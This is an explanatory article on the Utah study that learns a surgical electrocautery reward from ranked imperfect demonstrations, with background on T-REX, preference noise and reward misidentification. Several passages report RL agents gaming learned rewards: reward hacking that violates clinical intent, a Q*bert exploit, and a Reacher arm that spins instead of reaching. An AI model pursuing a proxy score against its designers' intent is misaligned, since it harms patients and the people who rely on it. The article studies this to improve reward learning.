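# Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations for Surgical Electrocautery: The Utah Study by Karimi, Ho, Thach, Kuntz and Brown

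## Why teach a surgical robot from rankings of imperfect attempts?

Electrocautery is the use of an electrically powered tool to cut or seal tissue. In 2024, Zohre Karimi, Shing-Hei Ho, Bao Thach, Alan Kuntz and Daniel S. Brown of the University of Utah taught a robot a simplified electrocautery task using only poor and partial attempts, along with labels marking the better attempt in each pair. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* describes the method and reports tests in simulation and on beef muscle. Karimi and Ho contributed equally. The team presented the paper at the 2024 International Symposium on Medical Robotics (ISMR), according to the list of Brown's papers in the University of Utah's *Publications*.

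In the task, one or more attachment points hold two pieces of tissue together, and the robot has to move the tip of its tool to each point and remove the attachment. The learned part of the system decides only where the tip goes next. This is a small part of an operation, but it is hard to automate for some of the same reasons as other surgery. Each decision affects the next, and soft tissue changes shape as the robot works. The team's practical motive is a growing shortage of surgeons. Robots that took over specific tasks could reduce surgeons' workload and might make some movements more precise, though surgery leaves little room for error.

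### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

A robot that learns from demonstration starts with recordings of the task. Each recording, called a demonstration or trajectory, is the sequence of observations from the start of an attempt to its end. In the Utah study, each observation combines 3D data from a depth camera with the position of the tool tip. A computer program, not a surgeon, generated the attempts. A suboptimal demonstration performs the task poorly or only in part.

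The robot has to learn a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. The most direct method is behavioral cloning (BC), which uses supervised learning to train the robot to predict the action that the demonstrator took in each situation. BC requires no definition of success, but the robot also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Small errors also compound, because one slightly wrong movement takes the tool to a position that no demonstration covers, and the next movement is likely to be worse.

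Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error. A reward function scores each observation, and training pushes the policy towards a high return, which is the sum of the scores along a trajectory. Karimi and colleagues argue that RL avoids the compounding problem because the robot practises from the positions that its own errors lead to. But someone has to supply the reward function. The Utah team learned it from pairwise preferences, which are labels that mark the better of two trajectories, and then ran RL with the learned reward function.

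### What earlier surgical work assumed

The team criticized two assumptions in earlier work on surgical robots that learned from demonstration. Some of that work assumed the robot knew the full state of the scene, including the positions and properties of its objects. Most of it also assumed the demonstrations were optimal or close to it.

One of the systems they cite relies on both assumptions. In *Learning from Demonstrations for Autonomous Soft-tissue Retraction*, Pore, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021) trained a robot to grasp the fat covering a kidney tumour and pull it aside. The policy received the position of the tumour's centre as an input, on the assumption that preoperative scans would provide it. An expert user recorded 35 demonstrations, grasping the fat near the tumour in each. A depth camera over an operating site, however, captures only the surfaces that face it, and in the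 Utah team's tissue-cutting task the robot has to infer where the attachment point lies from how the lifted tissue deforms.

The Utah team rightly limits its complaint about full knowledge to part of the field. One earlier system they cite, for example, used behavioral cloning on camera images to steer a tool inside the eye.

The complaint about near-optimal demonstrations is that they limit how well the robot can perform. With learning from demonstration, Pore and colleagues write, "the robot can only become as good as the human's demonstrations". They tried to get past that limit by combining imitation with RL. Part of the training signal came from a network that scored how closely the robot's behavior resembled the expert's. The rest came from a reward they wrote themselves, based on the distance to the tumour before the grasp and the distance to a target position after it. Their method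 therefore required both a hand-written reward and known positions.

Good demonstrations can be collected. Lin, Li and Au (2025), in *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots*, describe another group's system that learned tissue lifting, needle grasping and knot tying from camera images and succeeded nearly every time on real robots. But it needed 200 to 500 human demonstrations for each task, so the reason to learn from worse data is partly to avoid the effort of collecting good data.

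Learning from rankings also assumes that people can judge an attempt they could not perform. Karimi and colleagues cite research in which untrained people watched recordings of surgery and assessed the surgeons' skill quickly and accurately. On basic robotic exercises, untrained raters' scores correlated highly with those of experts. If that holds for robot attempts, a hospital would not need a surgeon to provide every label. The Utah experiments do not test this, because the researchers ranked the attempts with a formula.

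### Why not write the reward by hand?

A reward function only approximates what the surgeon wants, so a robot trained with reinforcement learning can find a shortcut that scores well on the reward but violates the clinical intent. This is called reward hacking. In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review of 220 studies, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) call it a persistent vulnerability of reinforcement learning.

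The simplest approach gives a reward only when the whole task succeeds. This is hard to exploit, but it gives the robot very little to learn from. *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps and lifts a needle before dropping it, yet gets no more reward than one that never touches the needle. A more detailed reward can give credit for partial progress, but engineers have to write a new one for each task, and these rewards typically depend on information that a simulator has and a real robot does not. Lin and colleagues point to an earlier tissue-retraction robot whose policy worked from images, but whose designers still had to track the gripper and the grasping point to compute its reward. A hand-written reward can therefore depend on full knowledge even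 when the policy does not.

Brown (2025) makes a more general argument for learning objectives from people in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, which calls manual reward design "highly challenging and error prone, even for domain experts". An engineer's reward may work well in familiar situations and produce bad behavior in a new one. He thinks demonstrations and preferences are often much easier to obtain, although they are noisy and ambiguous. Brown regards human input as a critical source of robustness, whereas much research on robust machine learning tries to withstand it or do without it. His laboratory, ARIA Lab, lists surgical rewards among its current projects, and its *Research* page explains that surgical tasks are "messy and everything is deformable and partially observed".

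Brown's argument is strongest when the goal is a matter of preference, such as how someone likes their groceries put away. The Utah task depends much less on preference. The researchers wrote a one-line score based on the distance from the tool tip to the nearest attachment point and used it to rank the attempts, but the robot had access only to the rankings. The task is a convenient test of whether rankings can replace a reward because there is a correct answer to compare against. It is weaker evidence that surgeons' goals are too complicated to write down.

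### The idea behind T-REX

The Utah method adapts Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), which Brown co-developed at the University of Texas at Austin. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that could account for observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning learns behavior from a given reward.

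Most inverse RL methods search for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. If the demonstrator performed the task badly, the learned reward favors the same mistakes. T-REX instead searches for a reward that scores better demonstrations above worse ones, so none of them has to be close to optimal.

Suppose a robot has three ranked attempts at electrocautery to learn from. In the worst, the tool wanders far from the attachment point. In the next, it comes within five centimetres, and in the best, it stops one centimetre short. An ordinary inverse RL method could learn a reward for hovering one centimetre away. T-REX learns a reward that gives better attempts a higher return, and a reward for being closer to the point would do this. That reward is even higher at the point itself, which none of the attempts reached, so an RL algorithm can then find a policy that goes there.

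The learned reward may not match the intended goal. If the better attempts also happened to be slower, a reward for slowness would fit the ranking equally well. More comparisons between more varied attempts make such coincidences less likely, and T-REX gets many comparisons from little data, since 12 ranked demonstrations yield 66 pairs. T-REX trains a classifier to predict the better trajectory in each pair from observations alone, so it doesn't need the demonstrator's actions.

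Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) proved in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that ordinary inverse RL can find a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal but still misses most of the task. Such a reward can give equal returns to two inferior policies even when one is far worse than the other. Ranking the trajectories rules out such a reward. Each comparison removes some of the candidate rewards, and about seven comparisons drawn at random from an idealized set would remove 99 percent of them, though researchers cannot draw comparisons this way in practice.

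The same authors showed that a learned policy is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator if the demonstrations fall short of the best possible performance by more than the combined loss in performance from errors in the learned reward and flaws in the final policy. A bad demonstrator is therefore easier to beat than a good one, so the size of an improvement means little unless we know how poor the demonstrations were. A user cannot check the condition in advance because that requires knowing the true reward.

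### The 2019 results

The main evidence for T-REX came from eight Atari games. To obtain demonstrations of varied quality, Brown and colleagues trained an RL agent on the real game score and saved copies of it at intervals. They recorded 12 full episodes per game from these partially trained agents and ranked the episodes by score. They hid the on-screen score and number of remaining lives so that the network learning the reward could not use them. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

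T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The comparison method in the table, behavioral cloning from observation (BCO), imitates a demonstrator whose actions are unknown.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | Did the learned reward track the true score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 | Yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | Yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 | Yes |
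| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | Less closely |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | Less closely |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | Less closely |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 | Yes |

The learned policies' scores are somewhat inflated, since each is the average from the best of three training runs. But the gap in Breakout, where T-REX scored 221.3 and the best demonstration scored 32, is far too large for that to explain. In Hero, however, T-REX scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235 and even BCO scored 2,167.

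Brown and colleagues attributed the difference largely to how well the learned reward extrapolated. They compared predicted and true returns on trajectories much better than any demonstration. Where the two rose together, the new policy surpassed the demonstrator. The same pattern appeared in simulated walking robots. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, travelled 46.9 units after training on its worst set of demonstrations, the best of which had covered 12.5. The correlation was weaker for Ant, a four-legged robot, and in one condition Ant covered 7.3 units after training with T-REX, compared with 54.6 in the best demonstration.

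Two of T-REX's successes need some qualification. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games without a decisive winner, which reflected how the demonstrations were played rather than the aim of the game. The policy still lost by less than the best demonstration had. In Q\*bert, the learned reward extrapolated poorly, yet the agent scored forty times as much as the best demonstration by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained. That score therefore does not show that T-REX had inferred the demonstrator's goal.

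The team also tried recordings of novice human players in five games, with rankings taken from the true scores. T-REX beat the best human demonstration in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. In those two games, as in Hero, the player has to find a way through a maze while balancing several aims, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. Brown and colleagues left that kind of task to future work. The Utah electrocautery task avoids this difficulty because it has one aim, reaching the attachment points, but an operation in which the surgeon must also spare nearby vessels and nerves would face it.

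## How does the robot turn rankings into a reward and then into movement?

The Utah team built two simulated electrocautery tasks, Sphere and Cutting, and trained the robot separately on each. Both ran in Isaac Gym, a physics simulator, with a model of one arm of the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research platform based on a commercial surgical robot. A fixed, simulated depth camera recorded each scene as a partial-view point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces facing the camera.

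The method has four stages. One neural network learns to compress the point clouds, and a program then generates attempts at the task and ranks them. A second network learns a reward function from the rankings, and finally reinforcement learning finds a policy that scores well on that reward function.

### The two simulated tasks

The Sphere task has no tissue. Two spheres represent the attachment points, and the tool has to reach both, in either order. Each sphere vanishes when the tool reaches it, so after the first is reached, the point cloud shows only the sphere the robot should go to next. This matters because the reward function and the policy depend only on the current observation and have no memory of where the tool has been.

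In the Cutting task, a single attachment point holds a 20 cm by 20 cm piece of tissue to a flat surface. A fixed routine lifts the tissue, and the robot must infer the point's location from the lifted tissue's shape. The simulator could not model cutting, so reaching the point counts as removing it.

The attachment point always lies within a rectangle of 2.5 by 5 cm in the half of the tissue nearer the robot. If the robot always went to the middle of that rectangle, it would never be more than 2.8 cm from the attachment point. The robot therefore needs the shape of the tissue only to guide the tool over the last few centimetres.

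Karimi and colleagues treat each task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The robot's actions change the true state of the scene, which includes the location of the attachment point. But the robot receives only observations, so the team had to learn a reward function that takes an observation as input.

A single view of the tissue may be enough when there is one attachment point, but it is much less reliable when there are several. In *Bayesian Retraction Optimization for Tissue Attachment Mapping in Surgical Dissection*, Ho, Thach and colleagues (2026) simulated tissue with up to ten circular areas of attachment. They trained 20 networks to label points on the underlying surface from a single partial view. On average, only about a third of the points a network labelled as attached were actually attached, and it found 58 percent of the attached points. Their robot therefore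 lifts the tissue repeatedly from different sides and updates a map of probabilities after each lift. The Cutting task avoids this problem because it has only one attachment point.

### Compressing the point clouds

A raw point cloud is a long, unordered list of coordinates. The Utah team trained an autoencoder to produce a shorter description. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short vector, then approximately reconstructs the input from that vector.

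The team first thins each point cloud to 256 points, or 768 coordinates. Five convolutional layers compute features of the points, and a pooling step keeps the largest value of each feature across the cloud, producing a vector of 256 numbers. The order of the points does not affect the vector because pooling takes a maximum. The second half of the network, the decoder, turns the vector back into a point cloud. If the rebuilt cloud closely matches the original, the vector has kept most of the information about the shape.

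Training needs a measure of how closely the two clouds match, and the team combined two:

reconstruction loss = Chamfer distance + λ × Earth Mover's distance

The Chamfer distance is the sum of the squared distances from each point in the original cloud to the nearest point in the rebuilt cloud, and from each point in the rebuilt cloud to the nearest point in the original. The Earth Mover's distance is the smallest total distance between paired points when every point in one cloud is paired with a different point in the other.

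The Sphere task shows why the Chamfer distance may not be enough. Suppose the original cloud has 128 points on each sphere, but the decoder puts 255 on the first and one on the second. If the spheres are small, every point still has a close neighbour in the other cloud, so the Chamfer distance is low. The Earth Mover's distance is high because it has to pair 127 of the original points on the second sphere with decoded points on the first.

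*A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction* (2016) proposed both distances for training networks that produce point clouds. The Chamfer distance is quick to compute because a computer can search for each point's nearest neighbour independently. The Earth Mover's distance is much slower and requires both clouds to have the same number of points, as Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Density-aware Chamfer Distance as a Comprehensive Metric for Point Cloud Completion*.

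Karimi and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' paper for the claim that the Chamfer distance captures coarse geometry but ignores density. Wu and colleagues do find it insensitive to density, but they consider it better at capturing fine detail than the Earth Mover's distance, which tends to favour the overall distribution of points. Using both distances makes sense on either account.

A more recent experiment also supports adding a second distance. *The Observable Wasserstein Distance* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on handwritten digits converted to point clouds. Training on the Chamfer distance alone gave sharp digits with unevenly spread points. When the input was noisy, this training also destroyed features that a distance related to the Earth Mover's distance preserved.

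The Utah team tried several values of λ and got the best results when the Earth Mover's term started at about a fifth the size of the Chamfer term, so the Chamfer distance dominated early training.

The autoencoder learns from a random collection of point clouds before any ranking. Each recorded attempt then contains its compressed vector for each point cloud instead of the cloud itself. If the autoencoder loses a detail, such as a slight fold near the attachment point, the reward network cannot recover it. Poor reconstruction later caused problems on real tissue.

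### Generating and ranking the attempts

The program that generated the attempts chose destinations at random. For each attempt, it first set how many attachment points the tool should reach. At each time step, it then picked either an attachment point or a random place in the workspace as the next destination. Every attempt had the same length and starting position.

Some of these demonstrations therefore reach an attachment point, and are poor mainly because the tool wanders before and afterwards. The reward network can learn from observations of the tool at that point, which makes the problem easier than if every demonstration stopped short of it.

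The program made 30 attempts in each scene, where a scene is one random placement of the spheres or one random attachment point under the tissue. The team compared attempts only within the same scene, so they didn't have to decide whether a mediocre attempt in an easy scene was better than a good one in a hard scene.

| Task | Scenes | Attempts | Pairs within scenes | Preferences drawn for training |
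|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 30 | 900 | 13,050 | 14,000 |
| Cutting | 60 | 1,800 | 26,100 | 14,000 |

A ranking of 30 attempts gives 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, so 30 scenes give 13,050. The team drew its 14,000 preferences with replacement, so the same pair could come up more than once. If every pair was equally likely, the draws would include about 8,600 different pairs for Sphere and 10,800 for Cutting.

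The researchers ranked the attempts with their one-line score, the ground-truth reward, which they applied to each observation. With *d* as the distance from the tool to the nearest attachment point, the formula is:

ground-truth reward = 1 / (d² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero and caps the score. With ε = 0.0001, and assuming distances are in metres, the score is 10,000 at the attachment point, 5,000 at 1 cm and about 99 at 10 cm. The return adds up the scores along the whole attempt, so one observation at the point contributes about as much as a hundred observations 10 cm away. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how often the tool came very close to an attachment point, and little on how far away it was the rest of the time.

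### Learning a reward from the rankings

The reward network takes a compressed description of the scene (256 numbers) and the three coordinates of the tool tip, and predicts the reward as a single number. The tool's position has to be a separate input because the scene description covers only the spheres or the tissue. Without the tool's position, the reward would stay the same wherever the tool moved until a sphere vanished, and RL would have much less to learn from.

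The team trained this network with the loss function from T-REX. Suppose that attempt B ranks above attempt A. The network predicts a reward for every observation in both attempts, and adding these up gives each attempt a learned return, J(A) or J(B). The formula then converts the two returns into a probability that B is better:

P(B is better) = exp(J(B)) / (exp(J(A)) + exp(J(B)))

loss = −log P(B is better)

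The loss is small when the network confidently gives the right answer and large when it confidently gives the wrong one. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all the pairs.

If B has a learned return of 3 and A has a return of 2, the probability that B is better is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the returns are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The correction is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is also larger when the order is wrong (0.73) than when it is right (0.27).

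The correction raises the reward of every observation in B and lowers the reward of every observation in A, all by the same amount, because the label does not indicate which moments made B better. If B contains some aimless wandering, the reward for wandering goes up too. But wandering also appears in many attempts that lose their comparisons, whereas observations close to an attachment point appear mostly in attempts that win. Over thousands of pairs, the changes to the reward for wandering largely cancel out, while the increases for being close to an attachment point add up.

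The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952. The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it if the attempts are the same length. The fixed length also rules out one kind of mistake T-REX made in 2019, when it learned a reward that favored long games of Pong.

The overall scale of the learned reward is not very informative either. Doubling the returns in the example to 6 and 4 raises the probability to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13 without changing the ranking. When the labels contain no errors, as here, the network can keep reducing its loss on correctly ordered pairs just by scaling up all its rewards. The robot's movement depends on where the reward is high and where it is low.

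### What changed from the original T-REX

The loss function is the same one Brown and colleagues used in their 2019 Atari experiments, but the data differ. The Atari reward network worked directly on images, four consecutive frames at a time, while the Utah network receives a compressed point cloud and a tool position from a single moment. The Atari agents learned from only 12 demonstrations per game, all in a single ranking. The Utah study uses 900 or 1,800 attempts, with a separate ranking for each scene.

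Brown and colleagues compensated for having so few demonstrations in two ways. They usually trained on pieces of trajectories, which gave them thousands of pairs from a short ranking. In most of the Atari games, they used 6,000 pairs of pieces, each piece 50 to 100 observations long. This made the labels less reliable, since a piece of a better game can be worse than a piece of a poor one. In the simulated walking tasks, they also trained five reward networks on different random pairs and averaged their outputs to reduce the risk of fitting quirks in the data.

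Karimi and colleagues include neither step in their outline of the algorithm, and their loss function adds up rewards over whole trajectories. They had less need to cut the attempts into pieces because their program could generate as many as they wanted. Cutting them would also have been riskier. Brown and colleagues reasoned that progress builds up as a game goes on, so in most Atari games they made sure that the piece from the better game started no earlier than the other. The Utah program chose each destination at random, so its attempts do not steadily progress that way.

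### Learning to move

In the last stage, the team trained the policy, which takes the same input as the reward network and chooses the tool's next position. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common RL algorithm. PPO runs the current policy, estimates which actions led to higher returns than expected, and makes those actions more likely. It also limits how much each update can change the policy, so a misleading batch of experience does less damage. The team collected this experience from 450 simulated robots running in parallel, and the learned reward network scored the robots' observations.

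The policy chooses a position in three dimensions. For each coordinate, a formula keeps the choice inside the workspace:

position = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × σ(output)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An output of 0 puts the tool in the middle of the range, and no output can send it outside. A standard controller then calculates how fast each joint must turn to bring the tool to the chosen position.

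Karimi and colleagues had the policy choose tool positions rather than tool or joint velocities, partly so that the robot's state and actions would match. A policy that controls the joints needs the joint angles as input, since many arrangements of the arm can put the tool in the same place. With position actions, the tool's three coordinates are enough. Position actions can also move the tool further in one step, so the robot explores more of the workspace early in training. They are easy to interpret too, because each action is the place where the tool will go next. In the team's simulations, policies that chose positions succeeded more often than those that chose tool or joint velocities.

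In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) compared 13 types of action, also using PPO, and found that the best choice in simulation may not be the best on a real robot. One task was to move the tip of a robot arm to a target, which is close to what the Utah robot has to do. In simulation, policies that chose joint velocities succeeded every time, and those that chose tip positions succeeded 99 percent of the time. On the real arm, the success rate stayed at 100 percent for joint velocities but fell to 25 percent for tip positions.

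Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, found a similar gap when a robot had to pick up a block using camera images. All four types of action they tested succeeded at least 98 percent of the time in simulation. On the real arm, joint velocities worked in all 12 trials, while small changes in the gripper's position and orientation worked in five. Azimi and colleagues think the gap comes partly from the extra step of converting gripper movements into joint movements, which passes on any mismatch between the simulated arm and the real one. The Utah system also has a conversion step.

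These results are a reason for caution about the Utah team's choice, but they may not apply directly. The policies in both studies issued commands at least 25 times a second and had to react to the arm's actual movements, so small control errors could build up quickly. The Utah policy instead picks a series of destinations and leaves the movement between them to a controller. Positions can also be used as targets by any robot that can reach them, an advantage neither study tested. A policy that outputs joint velocities for the dVRK cannot run on an arm with different joints. The Utah team needed this flexibility because its physical robot was a different model from the simulated one.

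## Did the robot do better than its demonstrations in simulation?

After training on the learned reward, the simulated robot succeeded close to 80 percent of the time on the Sphere task and 80 percent on the Cutting task. Karimi and colleagues also trained a policy on the ground-truth reward, the distance formula they had used to rank the attempts. That policy succeeded 85 percent of the time on Sphere and almost 90 percent on Cutting.

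The robot therefore did about 5 percentage points worse on Sphere and 10 worse on Cutting because it had to learn the reward from rankings. The policy trained on the formula also failed some of the time, so the learned reward probably didn't cause all the failures. Other likely causes are detail that the autoencoder lost and imperfect training of the policy.

### The imitation baselines

The team compared its method with three policies trained by behavioral cloning. One copied the better attempt in every labelled pair. Another copied the top 20 percent of the attempts (180 for Sphere and 360 for Cutting). The third copied expert demonstrations, equal in number to the suboptimal attempts.

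Beating a policy that copied the suboptimal attempts is not very impressive. Copying only the winner of each pair still includes many mediocre attempts, because the better of two random attempts ranks, on average, only about two-thirds of the way up the list. Cloning also suits these attempts badly because the program picked destinations at random. The same observation might come before a move to the attachment point in one attempt and a move to an empty corner in another. A cloned policy that predicts the average of those moves will go somewhere in between.

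Cloning from expert data should be harder to beat. Karimi and colleagues give their method's improvement over it as 64.13% on Sphere and 44.70% on Cutting, but their text does not say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Taking 80 percent as the robot's success rate on both tasks, the two readings imply quite different scores for the cloned policy:

| Policy | Sphere | Cutting |
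|---|---|---|
| RL on the learned reward | close to 80% | 80% |
| RL on the ground-truth reward | 85% | almost 90% |
| Cloning from expert data, if the gains are percentage points | about 16% | about 35% |
| Cloning from expert data, if the gains are relative | about 49% | about 55% |

On either reading, the robot did much better when it learned from rankings of poor attempts than when it copied good ones. This is the study's strongest result in simulation. But the rankings may not explain the whole gap. Although the team matched the number of demonstrations, the RL policy gained extra experience by practising in the simulator, while the cloned policies learned only from recordings.

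An imitation method that also practises would be a fairer comparison than cloning. Brown and colleagues tested one in 2019, Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which uses RL to train a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behavior from the demonstrations. GAIL did very badly in most of the Atari games. But in Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, GAIL trained on the middle of three sets of demonstrations travelled 10.99 units, compared with 5.40 for the best demonstration in that set and 10.10 for T-REX. So an imitator that practises can outperform its demonstrator without any rankings, and some of the Utah robot's advantage over cloning could come from practice alone.

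### How good was the demonstrator?

Karimi and colleagues do not report how often the demonstrations succeeded. They say that earlier methods, including T-REX, did better than their demonstrators. They claim that their own method often succeeds despite learning only from suboptimal attempts, and that it beats a policy that purely imitates the demonstrations, which is different from beating the demonstrations themselves.

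The Atari experiments allowed a direct comparison because a game score can keep rising past the demonstrator's best. Some of the Utah demonstrations reached every attachment point, so if success means reaching those points, the robot's success rate could at most equal theirs.

The robot could still have succeeded more often than the average demonstration. Whether it did depends on how the program chose the number of attachment points to reach in each demonstration. Karimi and colleagues say only that the number was sampled. If zero was allowed and every number was equally likely, about a third of the Sphere demonstrations and half of the Cutting demonstrations would have aimed for every point. A success rate of 80 percent would be well above both. But if the program always aimed for at least one point, nearly every Cutting demonstration would have reached its only point, and the robot would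 have succeeded less often than its demonstrator.

Success rates also don't measure wandering, the main fault of these demonstrations. A policy that goes straight to the attachment point and stays there gets a much higher return under the ranking formula than an attempt that visits the point once and leaves. The robot may well have beaten even the best demonstrations by this measure, and comparing returns in the same scenes would show whether it did.

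The program had a large advantage because it had the locations of the attachment points, while the robot had to find them from a partial view. A surgical robot will not usually have these locations in advance, so even matching the program's success rate would be useful.

### How many comparisons did the reward need?

To test how much data the method needed, the team repeatedly halved the training set and measured how often the learned reward ranked test pairs correctly. As the training set shrank, accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.721 on Sphere but stayed at about 0.77 to 0.79 on Cutting.

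Karimi and colleagues found that 6,525 pairs, half of all the possible pairs within scenes, were enough to reach 80 percent task success on Sphere. Cutting needed only 815, about one thirty-second of the possible pairs. At half a minute per comparison, one person would need about 54 hours to label the pairs for Sphere and seven hours for Cutting. Seven hours is realistic for a small study, although it would be a lot to ask of a surgeon for a single, simplified movement.

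Cutting needed less data, which is surprising because the attachment point is hidden. One possible explanation is that the point always lies in a small rectangle. A network could learn from few examples to reward being near the middle of that rectangle, and this reward would order many pairs correctly. More data would then make little difference, which would fit the flat accuracy on Cutting. However, it would also mean that the learned reward ignored the shape of the tissue.

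The expert cloning result is some evidence against this. A policy trained on expert attempts should at least have learned to go to roughly the right area, yet it succeeded only 35 or 55 percent of the time, depending on how one reads the reported gain. So going to the right area was probably not enough to reach 80 percent. A control policy that always moved to the middle of the rectangle would test this more directly.

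The ranking formula may also explain the flat accuracy. The team used a smaller constant in it for Cutting than for Sphere. If distances are in metres, a Cutting observation at the attachment point scores about 11 times as much as one a centimetre away, compared with twice as much on Sphere. A difference of a few millimetres can therefore decide which of two Cutting attempts ranks higher, and a reward that misorders many such pairs may still lead the tool to the right place.

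### Can an accurate reward still teach the wrong behavior?

A learned reward can also order attempts very accurately but produce terrible behavior. Tien, He and colleagues, including Brown, call this reward misidentification in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022).

In one of their tasks, Reacher, a simulated arm has to move its tip to a target. They trained a reward network on 52,326 labelled pairs, and it ordered 96.6 percent of test pairs correctly. But the policy trained on this reward reached the target only 10 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a policy trained on the true reward. The arm folded up and spun instead of reaching for the target.

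In the training data, fast rotation happened to correlate slightly with high reward, so the network learned to give a small bonus for speed. RL then increased the speed far beyond anything in the data. The fault was in the learned reward rather than in RL's optimization of it, because under that reward the spinning policy had a return of 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward had only 3.4.

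The Utah rewards were less accurate on test pairs, but the policies trained on them came close to those trained on the true reward. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward will work. It matters more whether RL can find a behavior, perhaps unlike any in the data, that the reward wrongly favors.

The Utah reward network could not have made the Reacher mistake because its inputs do not include the robot's speed or joint angles. When Tien and colleagues removed such irrelevant inputs from Reacher, performance improved drastically. Controlling the tool's position rather than the robot's joints therefore helped the Utah team avoid this mistake, as well as making training more efficient. The random attempts also covered much of the workspace, and the policy could not send the tool outside it, so RL had fewer unfamiliar positions where it could exploit errors in the learned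 reward.

Karimi and colleagues also plotted heat maps of the learned reward at many tool positions level with the attachment points. These maps can reveal a peak in the wrong place, but only at that height. The success rates are stronger evidence, because PPO pushes the policy towards high reward anywhere in the workspace, so a much higher peak elsewhere would probably have drawn the robot away from the attachment points. The evidence makes serious misidentification unlikely in these two tasks, at least in scenes like those used for testing.

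### What would change if people ranked the attempts?

In 2025, Brown described the Utah study as the first application of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to robot surgery. RLHF trains a reward function on people's judgments and then optimizes it with RL. Karimi and colleagues also call their work an instance of RLHF. But a formula supplied every ranking, so the study applied an RLHF algorithm to a surgical task without testing it with human feedback. According to Brown's CV, the paper was a finalist for the symposium's best paper award.

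Using a formula, as Tien and colleagues also did, gave the team a known reward to compare against. But people get tired, overlook details and change their minds, and a formula doesn't reproduce this.

Karimi and colleagues answer mainly by citing crowdsourcing research on surgical skill. But the untrained raters in that research judged human surgeons, and a robot's random movements may be harder or easier to judge. The team planned a user study to find out how well non-experts rank the attempts and how much their mistakes affect the reward. None of the papers Brown lists up to 2026 has a title that matches such a study.

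The T-REX experiments give some idea of what to expect. Brown and colleagues introduced errors into a ranking of Hopper demonstrations by swapping neighbours, and T-REX still performed reasonably well with up to about 15 percent of pairs in the wrong order. These errors were fairly mild, however, because neighbours in a ranking tend to be similar in quality.

They also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to watch pairs of Atari demonstrations and choose the better one. They collected six answers for each pair and used the most common, dropping the pair if there was a tie or if most workers were unsure. According to the main text, the labels were 63 to 88 percent accurate, but the appendix gives 58.6 percent for the racing game Enduro.

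With these labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, compared with seven when the rankings were correct. Its score in Enduro fell from 586.8 to 0.03. But in Beam Rider, where the labels were only 63 percent accurate, it scored slightly higher than it had with correct rankings, so the effect of noisy labels is hard to predict from their accuracy alone.

Tien and colleagues simulated people whose choices were partly random and people who skipped a pair of attempts when both were poor. In both cases, the reward's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policies performed far worse. The skipping result matters for learning from suboptimal demonstrations because a surgeon may not bother to choose between two bad attempts.

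People may also care about things the robot cannot observe. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. When the reward network received all the relevant information, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. When the researchers hid the state of the food, success fell to 4 percent, and the robot moved the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time even without seeing the food, so the missing information damaged the learned reward, not the robot's ability to do the task.

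The Utah tasks largely avoid this problem because the network can estimate the distance that determines the ranking. A surgeon, however, might also rank an attempt lower for scorching healthy tissue. The point cloud records the tissue's shape but not its color, so the network would have to be trained to match that ranking using some other difference between the attempts. Using surgeons' rankings instead of the formula's could therefore introduce a kind of misidentification that the simulations could not have revealed.

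### Asking for better feedback

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) try to reduce such mistakes by choosing comparisons more carefully. They select the attempt whose rank would be most informative for the reward network, then find its place in an ordered list by comparing it with attempts already there. Each placement implies many other preferences, so with a standard sorting method a person could rank 30 attempts in at most 119 comparisons instead of judging all 435 pairs.

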